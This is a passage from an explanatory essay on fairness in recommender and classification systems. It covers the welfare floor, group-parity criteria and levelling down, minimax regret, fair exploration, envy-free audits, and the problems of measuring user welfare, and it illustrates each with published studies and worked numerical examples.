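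*Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) repeated Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment with groups of AI agents built on language models. The agents also favoured the highest average with a floor, and agreed on it more often than human groups had. Their judgements varied with the underlying model and the language that described their personas. Language models learn from human writing, which includes decades of discussion of Rawls and of this experiment, so the agents' agreement adds little evidence about what impartial people would choose.

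A recommender could adopt the students' rule by maximising total welfare subject to U(u) ≥ f for every user, where f is the floor. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* calls the idea that everyone should reach a minimum *sufficientarianism*. In the three-user example, any floor above 0 and up to 2 selects R, and a floor above 2 and up to 4 selects Q. In the twelve-user example with ε = 0.1, a floor of 0.1 requires the platform to move user 3. The rule thus ensures that C gets something and still allows a gain for the nine who are worse off than user 3. Like a regret cap, however, a floor can be impossible to meet. If the catalogue contains nothing that a particular user likes, the platform has to lower the floor for everyone or make an exception.

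### Choosing for viewers and listeners

Incomes and harvests are more serious matters than an evening's television, and people might apply other standards to entertainment. Masthoff gave 39 students the ratings of three imaginary viewers for ten video clips and asked which clips the three should watch together if they had time for one, two and so on up to seven. Five of the clips show what was at stake:

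| Clip | John | Adam | Mary | Total | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 10 | 21 | 1 |
| D | 6 | 9 | 7 | 22 | 6 |
| E | 10 | 7 | 9 | 26 | 7 |
| F | 9 | 9 | 8 | 26 | 8 |
| G | 6 | 6 | 5 | 17 | 5 |

No single rule fit most students' choices. Seven students' choices matched maximising the total rating throughout. Five students' choices matched maximising the lowest rating, and six more departed from that rule only at the end. Another five maximised the total but left out any clip that somebody strongly disliked, which is the floor principle again. Almost everyone started with F, although E has the same total, so most students gave at least some weight to the least satisfied viewer.

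Eight students went further than any of these rules and chose G before D, even though D is at least as good for all three viewers and better for two. Two of these students explained that they were looking at the differences between ratings. Choosing G over D is levelling down, which suggests that some people's intuitions about fairness favour equality even when it benefits nobody.

In a second experiment, 22 university academic staff judged how satisfied each of three friends would be with a whole sequence of clips. They cared more than Masthoff had expected about each friend seeing their favourite, even if another friend hated it. People who judge a whole sequence may therefore accept a bad clip for one viewer if that viewer gets a favourite later. This supports sharing losses among users over time, which a platform can do because it chooses repeatedly.

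These viewers were hypothetical friends in one room. On a large platform, the people who gain from a user's worse recommendation are strangers, and studies of real listeners give little reason to expect users to make sacrifices for them. Khan, Herder and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of Fairness and its Impact on User Choices in Music Recommendation*, asked 28 people in the Netherlands to rank 20 songs, then labelled some of the songs by their connection with groups such as female artists or the LGBTQ+ community. When participants could revise their rankings, 24 changed nothing. Dinnissen, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Fairness and Diversity in User Choices and Perceptions*, interviewed 18 listeners as they made playlists. The listeners chose songs by taste, sometimes against the values they had expressed.

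Listeners may be more willing to accept a fairer system than to choose fairer recommendations one by one. In an online experiment with 500 people, Alves, Jannach and Ferrari (2024) adjusted recommendations to include more items that would make them fairer. People chose more of those items and thought no worse of the system's quality. They found the system fairer only when it came with an explanation of the adjustments.

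These studies of listeners all concern fairness towards artists or kinds of content. None tested whether people would accept a slightly worse match so that another user could keep a favourite provider, the sacrifice a welfare-maximising platform imposes. The experiments with veils and imaginary viewers suggest that many people would approve of this sacrifice as a general rule, provided that it leaves nobody with too little. Only Weidinger and colleagues have come close to testing whether people would still approve after learning that they were user 3, and their experiment involved trees rather than films.

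## How do group-fairness criteria judge the same allocations?

A platform that maximises total welfare gives every user's interests the same weight, but the users who lose may still be mostly women or mostly people over sixty. Machine-learning researchers usually check for this by comparing averages between groups. Most of their criteria come from classification, where a program makes a yes-or-no decision about each person, such as whether to offer a loan.

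Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, write many of these criteria in one general form. The designer chooses something to measure and which members of each group to count, then requires

−ε ≤ (average for group 1) − (average for group 2) ≤ ε.

The tolerance ε is the largest acceptable gap, so a smaller ε is a stricter requirement. In a recommender, the designer could apply this form in several ways:

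- *Equal average utility* measures user utility and counts everyone.
- *Equal accuracy* measures the share of each user's list that the user actually likes.
- *Demographic parity* measures whether the system shows a user a certain item, such as an advertisement for engineering jobs, and counts everyone.
- *Equality of opportunity* measures the same thing but counts only users for whom the item is suitable.

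Demographic parity and equality of opportunity can disagree. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women are qualified engineers, and the platform shows the advertisement to half of the qualified people in each group and to no one else. This allocation satisfies equality of opportunity but not demographic parity, because 30% of men and 15% of women see the advertisement.

The verdict on the four policies for users A, B and C also depends on what the designer measures. With A and B as one group and C as the other, the gaps between the groups' averages are as follows:

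| Policy | Total welfare | Gap in utility | Gap in normalised utility | Gap in regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 18 | 9 | 100 points | 4 |
| Q | 15 | 1.5 | 39 points | 3.5 |
| R | 16 | 5 | 28 points | 0 |
| S | 3 | 0 | 14 points | 5 |

P, the welfare optimum, has the largest gap in both utility and normalised utility, while S, the Pareto-dominated policy, has the smallest. Only the comparison of regrets shows that S serves A and B badly, because each could have had much more utility.

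### When a stricter requirement helps nobody

Suppose the platform maximises total welfare subject to a cap on the gap in average utility. It chooses P if the cap is at least 9, R if the cap is between 5 and 9, and Q if it is between 1.5 and 5. Only S meets a cap below 1.5. Tightening the cap raises C's utility from 0 to 2 and then to 4, but tightening it below 1.5 cuts the three users from 6, 5 and 4 units to 1 unit each. Randomising between Q and S makes this decline gradual but doesn't prevent it. At a cap of 0.75, the users' expected utilities are 3.5, 3 and 2.5.

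Hu and Chen prove that something similar can happen in classification. They study a classifier that uses a straight boundary to decide who gets a benefit. Training keeps errors low while limiting the statistical association between group membership and position relative to the boundary. A group's welfare is the share of its members who get the benefit.

Whenever the fairness constraint affects the classifier, tightening it somewhat further changes nobody's decision, because the decision boundary moves without crossing anyone, but it makes the classifier less accurate by its own measure. With more tightening, the boundary crosses someone, and in some cases that person loses the benefit and nobody else gains it. A decision-maker who always prefers the "fairer" classifier will therefore sometimes choose a Pareto-dominated one.

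Both groups can lose, as in the following example. A lender uses one cut-off score for everybody. Applicants from group 1 score 90, 80 and 70, and those from group 2 score 75, 60 and 50. The lender profits from lending to anyone who scores above 65, but a loan to either of the two lowest scorers would lose more than loans to the other four combined would earn.

| Largest acceptable gap in approval rates | Lender's cut-off | Approved in group 1 | Approved in group 2 |
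|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 65 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| One half | 72 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Zero | Above 90 | None | None |

The first tightening costs one applicant a loan and gets nobody else one. The second leaves both groups with nothing.

Hu and Chen tested their result on the Adult dataset, a standard collection of US census records, with women and men as the groups. As they raised the tolerance from zero to about 0.175, where the constraint stopped having an effect, the groups' welfare did not move steadily in one direction. Some stricter settings were Pareto-dominated by looser ones.

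This is evidence against treating a smaller gap as an improvement in itself. It does not show that parity requirements usually do harm, and in the four-policy example the early tightening helped the worst-off person. The classifier is also more constrained than most recommenders because it must use one boundary for everyone, while a recommender can give each user a different list. A recommender has to level down only when it cannot raise the worse-off group, for example because the catalogue has little that the group likes.

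In their 2023 paper *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argue more broadly that many fairness methods reach equality by making every group worse off, or by bringing better-served groups down to the level of the worst-served. They also argue that researchers seldom measure or report enough to justify this.

### Equal satisfaction on matching platforms

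Levelling down is hardest to avoid where users are recommended to one another. Do and colleagues examine a method that maximises

total utility − β × standard deviation of users' utilities,

where a higher β puts more weight on equality. For any number of users from five upwards, they construct a case in which some value of β leaves every user, even the worst-off, with less than any of their own concave welfare functions would. As β grows without limit, total utility falls to zero.

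This could happen on a dating platform. Suppose Eve would match with any of four other people, who would not match with one another, and each match is worth 1 unit to both people in it. If the platform introduces Eve to all four, she gets 4 units and they get 1 each, for a total of 8 and a standard deviation of 1.2. Eve is in every match, so she always has as much as the other four combined, and all five can be equal only if the platform makes no introductions. Once β exceeds about 6.7, that is the method's best policy.

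The same arithmetic rules out equal average numbers of matches for men and women when the two groups differ in size, unless the platform produces no matches at all. Suppose a platform matches 75 men with 50 women, as in Tomita and Yokoyama's simulation. Each match adds one to both groups' totals, so women average 1.5 times as many matches as men under any policy that produces matches. To compare the sexes on such a platform, a designer has to measure something else, such as how far each group falls short of what it could have had.

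Do and colleagues found milder levelling down in their experiment with about 13,000 Twitter users. When utilities were already close to strict equality, strengthening the equality penalty reduced the utility of better-off users without raising that of the worst-off. When total utility was above half its maximum, their concave welfare functions gave the worst-off tenth of users more utility than the equality penalty did for the same total.

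### What the total leaves out

These results count against strict equality of outcomes, but there are still good reasons to look at groups.

One is that total welfare does not depend on who loses. If a minority makes up a tenth of users, average welfare across the platform is

0.9 × (majority's average) + 0.1 × (minority's average).

If 90% of users belong to the majority and 10% to the minority, a change that gives each majority user 1 unit of utility and takes 8 from each minority user raises average welfare by 0.1. Viviano and Bradic (2020), in *Fair Policy Targeting*, object that maximising welfare gives the minority's average little weight and so disproportionately favours the majority. A utilitarian can reply that the weight is small only because the group is small, and that each person still counts equally. That reply is weaker if the same group also loses out in hiring, lending and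 housing, because a platform that counts only the utility of its own recommendations ignores those losses.

The platform's utility estimates may also be wrong in ways that reflect past discrimination. Suppose an advertisement for engineering jobs is worth 10 units to a qualified woman and one for clerical jobs is worth 7. Because the platform has rarely shown women engineering advertisements, it has little evidence of their interest and estimates the engineering advertisement's value to her at 6. It then shows her the clerical advertisement and records a regret of zero, although she has lost 3 units. It also collects no data that would correct the mistake. Equality of opportunity would require the platform to show the engineering advertisement to qualified women and qualified men at the same rate. Equal average utility would be less reliable, because the platform would check it with the same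 faulty estimates.

Some unequal treatment may be wrong even if the estimates are accurate. If men click on advertisements for senior jobs slightly more often than women do, showing those advertisements only to men could raise total utility. Many people would still call this discrimination, and in some settings it would legally count as discrimination. The objection is to how the platform treats women, so raising total utility does not answer it.

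Jobs also differ from films because people compete for them. If the platform shows a job advertisement to fewer men, the women who see it have a better chance of being hired. The change may therefore help someone, even if it looks like levelling down when the designer counts only advertisements seen. This defence does not apply to films or songs, because one person's enjoyment of them does not reduce another's.

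### Choosing only among undominated policies

A designer can account for group differences without wasting welfare. Viviano and Bradic propose first discarding every policy that is Pareto-dominated in terms of the groups' average welfare, then choosing the least unfair of the rest, using a measure of unfairness that the designer supplies. In the four-policy example, the first step removes S, and the second selects Q if unfairness means the gap in average utility between groups.

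The order of the steps matters most when a platform is allocating something scarce. Suppose there are 100 places on a training programme and two groups of 100 people. A place is worth 3 units to anyone in group 1 and 1 unit to anyone in group 2. Giving nobody a place produces perfect equality, but every undominated policy fills all 100 places. The undominated policy that gives 25 places to group 1 and 75 to group 2 also produces perfect equality, with an average of 0.75 units in each group. Its total is 150 units, half of the 300 that would come from giving every place to group 1.

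Viviano and Bradic tested their method on 335 undergraduates who had applied to an entrepreneurship programme in North America, 26% of them women. Each rule could select at most 150 applicants. The table shows the estimated share of each sex who would be working in their start-up after the programme.

| Selection rule | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total, with gender as an input | 37.6% | 27.2% |
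| Highest total, without gender as an input | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Same, and women must gain at least as much as men | 33.1% | 26.5% |
| Undominated rule with the most equal selection rates | 43.3% | 20.8% |

The third-row rule, which has the most restrictions, is worse for both women and men than the first-row rule. Ignoring gender also hurt women considerably in this case. Viviano and Bradic's own rule is not dominated, but it leaves about five more women and sixteen fewer men working in their start-ups than the first-row rule does. These estimates are rough because the data include fewer than 90 women.

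That exchange points to a weakness in the method, which gives fairness absolute priority over the total when it chooses among undominated policies. Suppose the three users had a fifth option that gave A and B 4.1 units each and C 4.01. It would be undominated, because C gets 0.01 more than under Q, and its gap of 0.09 would be the smallest of the undominated policies. The method would choose it, although A and B together would lose 2.8 units compared with Q.

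Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell instead propose minimum rates, which require each group to reach an acceptable standard but do not require groups above it to come down. Most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students chose the same floor principle for individuals. In the four-policy example, a platform that maximised total welfare while meeting such a minimum would never choose S.

### The weights hidden in a constraint

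Choosing among undominated policies means deciding how much each group's welfare counts. In the entrepreneurship test, the rule with the most equal selection rates maximised a weighted sum of the two groups' average welfare, with a weight of 0.92 for women and 0.08 for men. Maximising total welfare gives women a weight of about 0.27, their share of the applicants.

Hu and Chen show how to recover such weights from a finished allocation. They imagine a planner who maximises a weighted sum of utilities with a fixed amount to give out. The planner stops moving benefits between people when the last unit counts equally wherever it goes, so each person's weight must be proportional to

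1 / (what that person would gain from a little more).

In the earlier example where Gita and Hal share ten slots, suppose Gita gets twice as much utility as Hal from any number of slots. The split that maximises their total utility implies equal weights. Splitting the slots equally implies that Hal's utility counts twice as much as Gita's, and equalising their utilities implies that it counts four times as much. Someone who finds a weight of four excessive has a reason to reject equal utility in this case, though that weight may be acceptable to someone who thinks Hal has been treated unjustly.

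The planner's budget is whatever the classifier gave out, so these weights describe how the classifier divided the benefits but not whether it withheld any. A lender that approves too few people could still have reasonable weights. Among the four policies, no set of positive weights makes S the best, because Q gives everyone more than S does.

In *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) derive weights for a firm that maximises profit under demographic parity. Without the constraint, the firm selects everyone who brings a profit. Suppose it equalises selection rates by accepting a loss of up to 2 units on each member of a disadvantaged group and requiring a profit of at least 1 unit from each member of an advantaged group. It would make the same choices without the constraint if it added 2 units of public benefit to the profit from each disadvantaged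 person and subtracted 1 unit for each advantaged person. Allowing a smaller gap between selection rates gives these public-benefit scores more weight relative to profit.

Parity can lead to levelling down because the constraint's negative score makes serving an advantaged person count as a harm in itself. A designer who wanted to help the disadvantaged group without valuing losses to the other group could keep the positive score and set the negative one to zero.

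Rolf and colleagues prefer to state such trade-offs openly, and they illustrate this with 39,817 YouTube videos. They measure quality using the estimated probability that a video promotes a debunked conspiracy theory. Starting from the policy with the most engagement, the platform could raise average quality by 1.1% while losing 0.1% of engagement. When quality already had a high weight, raising average quality by another 0.3% meant losing 5.2% of engagement. Quality here depends on a single imperfect score, but a designer who can see these trade-offs can better decide where to stop than one who only sets a tolerance.

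### Minimising the worst group's regret

Group criteria can also use regret. Diana, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms and Learning for Fair Portfolio Design*, consider an investment firm that can offer only a few portfolios to many customers. Each customer accepts risk up to a personal limit, and riskier portfolios have higher expected returns. A customer's regret is the return on a portfolio made for that customer alone, minus the return on the best available portfolio within the limit. The firm chooses its products to minimise

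the largest, over all groups, of the average regret of the group's members.

This resembles a platform that can keep only some of its providers. Suppose the firm can offer only one product. Eight customers could earn up to 10% within their risk limits, and two more cautious customers could earn up to 6%. Customers who find the product too risky keep cash and earn nothing.

| Product | Regret of each bold customer | Regret of each cautious customer | Average regret |
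|---|---|---|---|
| 10% return | 0 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 6% return | 4 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Random: 10% product with probability 0.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Minimising average regret selects the 10% product, while minimising the worst group's regret selects the 6% one. Randomising between products can reduce both groups' expected regret to 2.4. Diana and colleagues prove that the advantage of randomising can grow in proportion to the number of groups. But the 2.4 is an average over many draws, and on any single draw either one group gets nothing it wants or the other gets a poor return. Randomising is therefore better suited to a platform that can change its selection frequently than to a firm whose customers invest once.

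The paper also gives a simple argument for preferring this rule to equalising regrets. If every group has regret e under the equal solution, the largest regret under the minimax solution is at most e, so no group can be worse off than under the equal solution. The same argument works for utility. Maximising the lower average leads to Q, which is better for everyone than S, the result of requiring equal averages.

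Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, apply the idea to prediction errors. Their algorithm trains a model, finds each group's error and multiplies that group's weight by

exp(η × error), where η sets the size of the step.

Badly served groups therefore count more in the next round. The final rule picks at random among the models from all the rounds. With K groups, the largest group error is within δ of the lowest possible after ln K / (2δ²) rounds. For ten groups and a δ of 0.01, that is about 11,500 rounds. A second version minimises the overall error while capping each group's error, much as a recommender could maximise welfare while capping regret.

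One study compared the minimax rule with equal error rates on COMPAS, a dataset of 4,904 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. The task was to predict who would reoffend within two years, and the groups were defined by race and sex. Under the minimax rule, the groups' error rates ranged from about 29.5% to 32.5%. Under equal error rates, all of them were between 38% and 39%, so every group was worse off.

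Equal error rates could have been reached with less damage. Diana and colleagues point out that one could start from the minimax solution and add errors for the better-served groups until all had the same rate, here 32.5%. That would still be levelling down, but it would not hurt the group with the highest error. The rise to 38% or more therefore reflects the method and type of model as well as the criterion.

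Minimising the largest error can also help a different group from minimising the largest regret. Suppose the best possible model for group X has an error of 30% and the best for group Y has an error of 10%, while a shared model has errors of 32% and 20%. A rule that minimises the largest error would prioritise X, although its error can fall by only 2 points. A rule that minimises the largest regret would prioritise Y, whose error is 10 points higher than it could be. Regret is the better measure if the aim is to correct neglect by the system, but error is more relevant if the aim is to help whoever is badly served for any reason. Where one group dominates either measure, averaging over the few worst-affected groups, the conditional value at risk described earlier, also takes account of the other badly affected groups.

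### Who bears the cost of learning?

Groups can also differ in how much they lose while a system is learning, a loss that learning theorists call regret. Baek and Farias (2021) show in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* that the most efficient way to learn can place all of this loss on a disadvantaged group.

Suppose a new series is worth 4 units to everyone, but the platform doesn't know this yet. The best alternative is worth 5 units to viewers in group A and 8 to viewers in group B. Each trial therefore loses 1 unit for a viewer in A or 4 units for a viewer in B. Smaller differences take more trials to detect, so suppose the platform would need 1,600 trials to rule the series out using only viewers in A, and 100 using only viewers in B.

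| How the platform learns | Loss to A | Loss to B | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group separately | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| All trials on A | 1,600 | 0 | 1,600 |
| 50 trials on B, the rest on A | 1,550 | 200 | 1,750 |

Running all the trials on A minimises the total loss and gives B the entire benefit of sharing data. A, whose alternatives were worse to begin with, gains nothing compared with learning alone. Baek and Farias prove that, under broad conditions, every policy with the lowest possible total regret divides the benefit this way.

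They propose maximising the Nash product of the groups' savings instead. In the example, A saves x units if B takes x trials, and B saves 400 − 4x, so the product is highest at x = 50. Total losses rise by about 9%, but both groups benefit. In general, the Nash solution keeps at least a share of order 1/√G of the efficient policy's savings, where G is the number of groups. In a case study on dosing the blood thinner warfarin, it spread the savings more evenly across patients of different races and ages, with a small increase in total regret.

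The efficient policy leaves A no worse off than it would have been alone, so A's complaint is about how the platform divides the gains from cooperation. This complaint is weaker than C's under policy P, which gives C nothing when another policy would have given it 4 units. A's complaint becomes stronger if the platform uses group A for every new series it releases.

### Fair between groups, unfair between individuals

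Equal averages can hide differences within a group, as they did under Q when A and C formed one group and B the other. In *Stairway to Fairness* (2025), Rampisela and colleagues applied the same measures to groups and to individuals on three datasets, and found that recommendations could be very fair between groups but very unfair between individuals.

Do and colleagues extend their method to groups by adding up members' utilities and then applying a concave function to each group's sum. They acknowledge that this does not account for inequality within a group. Using sums also distorts comparisons between groups of different sizes. For example, ten people with 5 units each have a sum of 50, while a thousand people with 1 unit each have a sum of 1,000, so the method would give priority to the ten people who are better off. Using averages instead of sums avoids this distortion.

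Using several attributes separately does not solve the problem either. In this example, the four combinations of race and sex are equally common:

| | Women | Men | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black users | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| White users | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Women and men get the same on average, and so do Black and white users, but Black women and white men get a quarter of what Black men and white women get. A designer can catch this by adding each combination of gender and race as a group. Diana and colleagues' minimax algorithm permits this because its groups may overlap.

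Dividing users into smaller groups protects more of them in principle, because a smaller group's average hides less individual regret. If every user is a separate group, the worst group's average regret is the maximum regret. But smaller groups also make it harder to tell which users need protection, because the uncertainty in a group's average shrinks roughly with the square root of its size. An estimate for 100 users is about ten times as uncertain as one for 10,000.

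## Can regret and welfare be measured in a working system?

The calculations so far have mostly taken users' utilities as given. To calculate total welfare and maximum regret, a real platform would need to know how much each user benefits from the recommendations and the most that user could have benefited. It would also need a common scale for adding and comparing these benefits across users. Platforms have none of this information, so researchers use substitutes.

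### Clicks and viewing time

Netflix has excellent data on what people watch, but these data don't measure how much people benefit. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) fits a model of viewing choices to data on two million users and about 7,000 titles. It estimates that engagement would fall by 4% if Netflix returned to the kind of algorithm it used ten years earlier, by 12% if it recommended the most popular titles to everyone, and by 16% if it recommended titles at random. Engagement here means watching something for a set number of minutes on a given day.

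The researchers decline to turn these figures into precise claims about users' welfare. In their model, a recommendation adds a bonus to a title's appeal. That bonus could mean that Netflix saved someone a long search, or that it nudged them into watching something they would have been just as happy without. Recommending a title to an average user triples the chance that they watch it, so a platform that infers utility from viewing is partly measuring the effect of its own recommendations.

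People also choose things that don't make them better off. The reasons Uğurel and Yabe list include temptation, habit and settling for the first acceptable option. Someone who lets episodes run until two in the morning and regrets it the next day spends more time watching than someone who watches one film and loves it.

In shops, measuring welfare by purchases leaves out the effect of prices. Kaye (2025), who studied hotel bookings using Expedia data, points out that personalised recommendations help travellers find rooms that suit them better but also give hotels a reason to charge more. A traveller who books a better room at a higher price may be no better off.

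### The best outcome nobody has observed

User regret is measured against the outcome a user would get under the policy that is best for that user alone. No platform runs such a policy, so nobody has seen that outcome. Uğurel and Yabe add that a platform cannot observe what a user would have experienced without a recommendation, and that withholding recommendations at scale raises ethical and commercial problems. They therefore used a simulation.

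One substitute is the list the platform predicts is best for the user. But a platform that misjudges a user's tastes can then record zero regret for them, as in the earlier example of the engineering advertisement.

A platform can also run a randomised experiment, or *A/B test*, which gives some users a new system while others keep the old one. This measures the average effect reliably, but each person is in only one group, so the platform cannot observe what any individual gained or lost. An average gain of 1 unit could mean that everyone gained 1, or that half of the users gained 3 and the other half lost 1.

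A model fitted to past choices can estimate what people would have done under other policies. Zielnicki and colleagues tested such a model against an experiment in which Netflix randomly showed people more or fewer titles from certain categories. The model's predictions of what viewers would switch to correlated at 0.86 with the experimental results. This is good evidence that the model can predict typical substitutions between kinds of title, but it does not establish that the model can find the best possible outcome for one unusual viewer.

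### A common scale

Most studies assume that users' utilities share a common scale. Studies that measure utility in hours count an hour the same for a retired person with free evenings as for a parent with forty minutes to spare. Those that measure it in money, as economists do with *consumer surplus* (what buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they paid), tend to give more weight to people with more money. The ethical objections to comparing people's utilities apply to both measures.

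Researchers who test recommenders on past data often use a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of ten recommended items that are relevant. These scores may not be comparable across users. A user with four relevant items in the data can score at most 0.4, even with a perfect list, and will appear worse served than someone with fifty relevant items who scores 0.5.

### How one bad estimate can determine the maximum

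Errors in these substitutes affect maximum regret much more than total welfare. Suppose a new policy reduces every user's regret from 2 units to 1 on a platform with 10,000 users. One account belongs to a café that plays videos all day. The platform mistakes this for a strong interest in those videos and estimates the account's regret at 50 under both the old and new policies.

| | Old policy | New policy |
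|---|---|---|
| True regret of every user | 2 | 1 |
| Estimated average regret | 2.005 | 1.005 |
| Estimated maximum regret | 50 | 50 |
| Estimated 99th percentile | 2 | 1 |
| Estimated average of the worst 1% | 2.48 | 1.49 |

The new policy halves everyone's regret, but the estimated maximum doesn't change. A platform following the minimax-regret rule would have no reason to adopt the policy, and might give the café better recommendations by making other users' recommendations worse.

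The 99th percentile is the regret that 99% of users do not exceed, so a single bad estimate has no effect on it. But it also doesn't reflect how much more the remaining 1% lose, and on a platform with a million users, that 1% is 10,000 people. If 50 users really did lose 50 units each under the new policy, the 99th percentile would still be 1, while the average of the worst 1%, which is the conditional value at risk from earlier sections, would rise to 25.5. The tail average is therefore usually the better choice, although one bad estimate still moves it a little.

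Ordinary estimation errors also inflate the maximum. If everyone's true regret is 1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, the largest estimate will be about 2.9 among 10,000 users and 3.4 among a million. Maximum regret would seem to grow as the platform attracted more users, even though nobody was worse off. The 99th percentile would be about 2.2 in both cases, which is also too high but allows platforms of different sizes to be compared.

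### Minority tastes that the estimates miss

A percentile or tail average cannot help when the platform underestimates regret, and it is most likely to underestimate regret for people with unusual tastes. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) explains how this happens. Many recommenders store ratings in a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Most cells are empty, so the system fills them in by assuming that a few broad patterns explain everyone's tastes. It keeps the strongest patterns and discards the rest as noise.

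In a small example, 90 readers rate a bestseller 1 and a poetry book 0, while 10 readers do the reverse. The strength of each pattern, called its *singular value*, is the square root of the number of readers who share it, which is 9.5 for the bestseller and 3.2 for the poetry. If the system has only enough data to keep patterns stronger than 3.5, it discards the poetry pattern and estimates that the ten poetry readers have no interest in poetry. In the model of Fedorova and colleagues, such readers get popular items instead. Each poetry reader loses 1 unit, but the system estimates their regret as zero.

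Other users can correct this. If 30 of the bestseller readers also give the poetry book a rating of 0.5, the strength of the weaker pattern rises to about 3.8 and the system keeps it. The poetry readers then get poetry, and the 30 bestseller readers still get the bestseller because they rate it higher. If they had rated the poetry above 1, the system would have misclassified them as poetry readers.

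Fedorova and colleagues tested the idea on data from Goodreads, a site where people record the books they read. They trained a language model to recommend young-adult books, and it mostly recommended popular ones to readers who preferred niche authors. They then altered the data to simulate 80% of the readers of popular books adding niche books to their shelves. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved considerably, and overall accuracy barely changed. Few real campaigns could recruit 80% of mainstream readers, so the test shows that the mechanism works but not that it is practical.

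In a survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 said they had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to change other people's feeds. Such behaviour makes clicks an even less reliable measure of what the person clicking enjoys.

### Testing whether users would prefer someone else's recommendations

An auditor can avoid the problem of a common scale by asking a narrower question. Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems*, ask whether any user would be better off with another user's recommendations. A system is *envy-free*, up to a tolerance ε, if for every pair of users m and n,

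(m's utility from n's recommendations) ≤ (m's utility from m's own recommendations) + ε.

Both utilities belong to m, so the auditor doesn't have to decide whether m's enjoyment counts as much as n's. With ε = 0, doubling all of m's utilities doesn't change the result. With a positive ε, the result depends on scale, but only on the scale of m's own utilities.

The platform doesn't know how m would react to n's recommendations, so the auditor has to find out by experiment. At each step, the auditor shows m either the usual recommendation or the one another user would have received in the same situation, and records m's response. The auditor stops once another user's recommendations are clearly better for m, or once it is clear that none of those tested is more than ε better. The method protects m during the audit by keeping average utility above a chosen share of its usual level.

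Comparing every user with every other would take too long on a large platform, so Do and colleagues use a weaker certificate. It allows a share of users to be envious and lets each of the rest envy a small share of other users. If both shares are 10% and the auditor wants 95% confidence, testing 41 users against 75 others each is enough, however many users the platform has.

But 10% of users is a lot of people, and could easily include a minority whose tastes are badly served. By the same formula, allowing only one user in a thousand to be envious would require testing 4,095 users against 118 others each. To be sure that no user has a very large loss, one would have to test everyone.

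Do and colleagues tested the audit on film ratings and music listening histories. An algorithm filled in preferences, so no real users saw the alternative recommendations. The audit correctly distinguished systems with envy from systems without it. Where there was envy, the audit improved users' recommendations while it ran, because it found lists they liked better.

They also used the music data to compare envy-freeness with equal utility. A policy that penalised unequal utility lowered total utility by 10% and left 61% of users preferring someone else's recommendations by more than 0.05, with rewards between 0 and 1. Giving every user their own best recommendations created no envy, although their utilities were unequal.

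Envy gives a lower bound on regret. If m would gain 3 units from n's recommendations, then m's best possible outcome is at least 3 units above what m gets now. But users can have high regret without envying anyone. When Do and colleagues used a model so simple that it gave everyone the same popular items, nobody envied anyone, though many users could have had something better. Similarly, an opera fan has nobody to envy if the platform doesn't recommend opera to anyone. The audit can therefore prove that some users have high regret, but finding no envy doesn't prove that every user's regret is low.

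### What field experiments have found

*Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* (Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov, 2024) comes closer than most studies to measuring users' welfare on a live platform. In a large randomised experiment, an online retailer showed some shoppers personalised rankings and showed all the others the same bestseller list. Shoppers with personalised rankings searched and bought more. The researchers then fitted a model of how people search and estimated that personalisation substantially increased consumer surplus, even though the algorithm gave some weight to the retailer's profit. According to Uğurel and Yabe, the gains were unevenly distributed. An increase in the total doesn't show whether some shoppers would have been better off with the bestseller list.

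*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment at Netflix on which titles gain viewing when recommendations improve. The experiment followed 8,559,252 subscribers for 60 days between February and April 2025. The control group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other group received every improvement Netflix released during the test. The improvements increased total viewing and shifted it from the most popular titles to moderately popular ones. Viewing of the most niche titles changed very little.

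The paper explains this with a model in which the recommender recommends popular titles when it has too little evidence of what someone would like. Better algorithms need less evidence, which helps fans of moderately popular titles most. Fans of blockbusters already get good matches, and the most niche titles still have too few viewers to learn from.

If the users with the highest regret are mostly fans of very niche titles, these improvements probably raised total welfare without reducing maximum regret much. This is only an inference, because the experiment's results are by title, not by user, and a niche title's viewers may also enjoy many popular titles.

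### Measuring inequality in A/B tests

LinkedIn, the professional networking site, has looked for uneven effects on users directly. Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness through Experimentation*, describe how it added a measure of inequality to its A/B tests. The measure is the *Atkinson index*, which economists use to compare income distributions. If x is a user's number of visits, or *sessions*, then

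A = 1 − (average of x^(1−α))^(1/(1−α)) / (average of x), for α ≠ 1.

The index is zero if everyone has the same number of sessions. A higher α means a stronger aversion to inequality, as in α-fairness. We can read the index as the share of all sessions that a decision-maker would give up to have the rest spread equally. That person would therefore consider a feature that raises the index by 0.01 as harmful as losing about 1% of sessions.

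To choose α, the researchers propose asking decision-makers to imagine a site with a million sessions a week, 95% of them from the more active half of its members. The decision-makers then say how many sessions they would give up to bring that share down to 70%. With α = 0.5, the index is 0.28 for the 95/5 split and 0.04 for the 70/30 split, so a decision-maker with this α would accept any total above about 749,000. Someone who would not go below 900,000 has a lower α.

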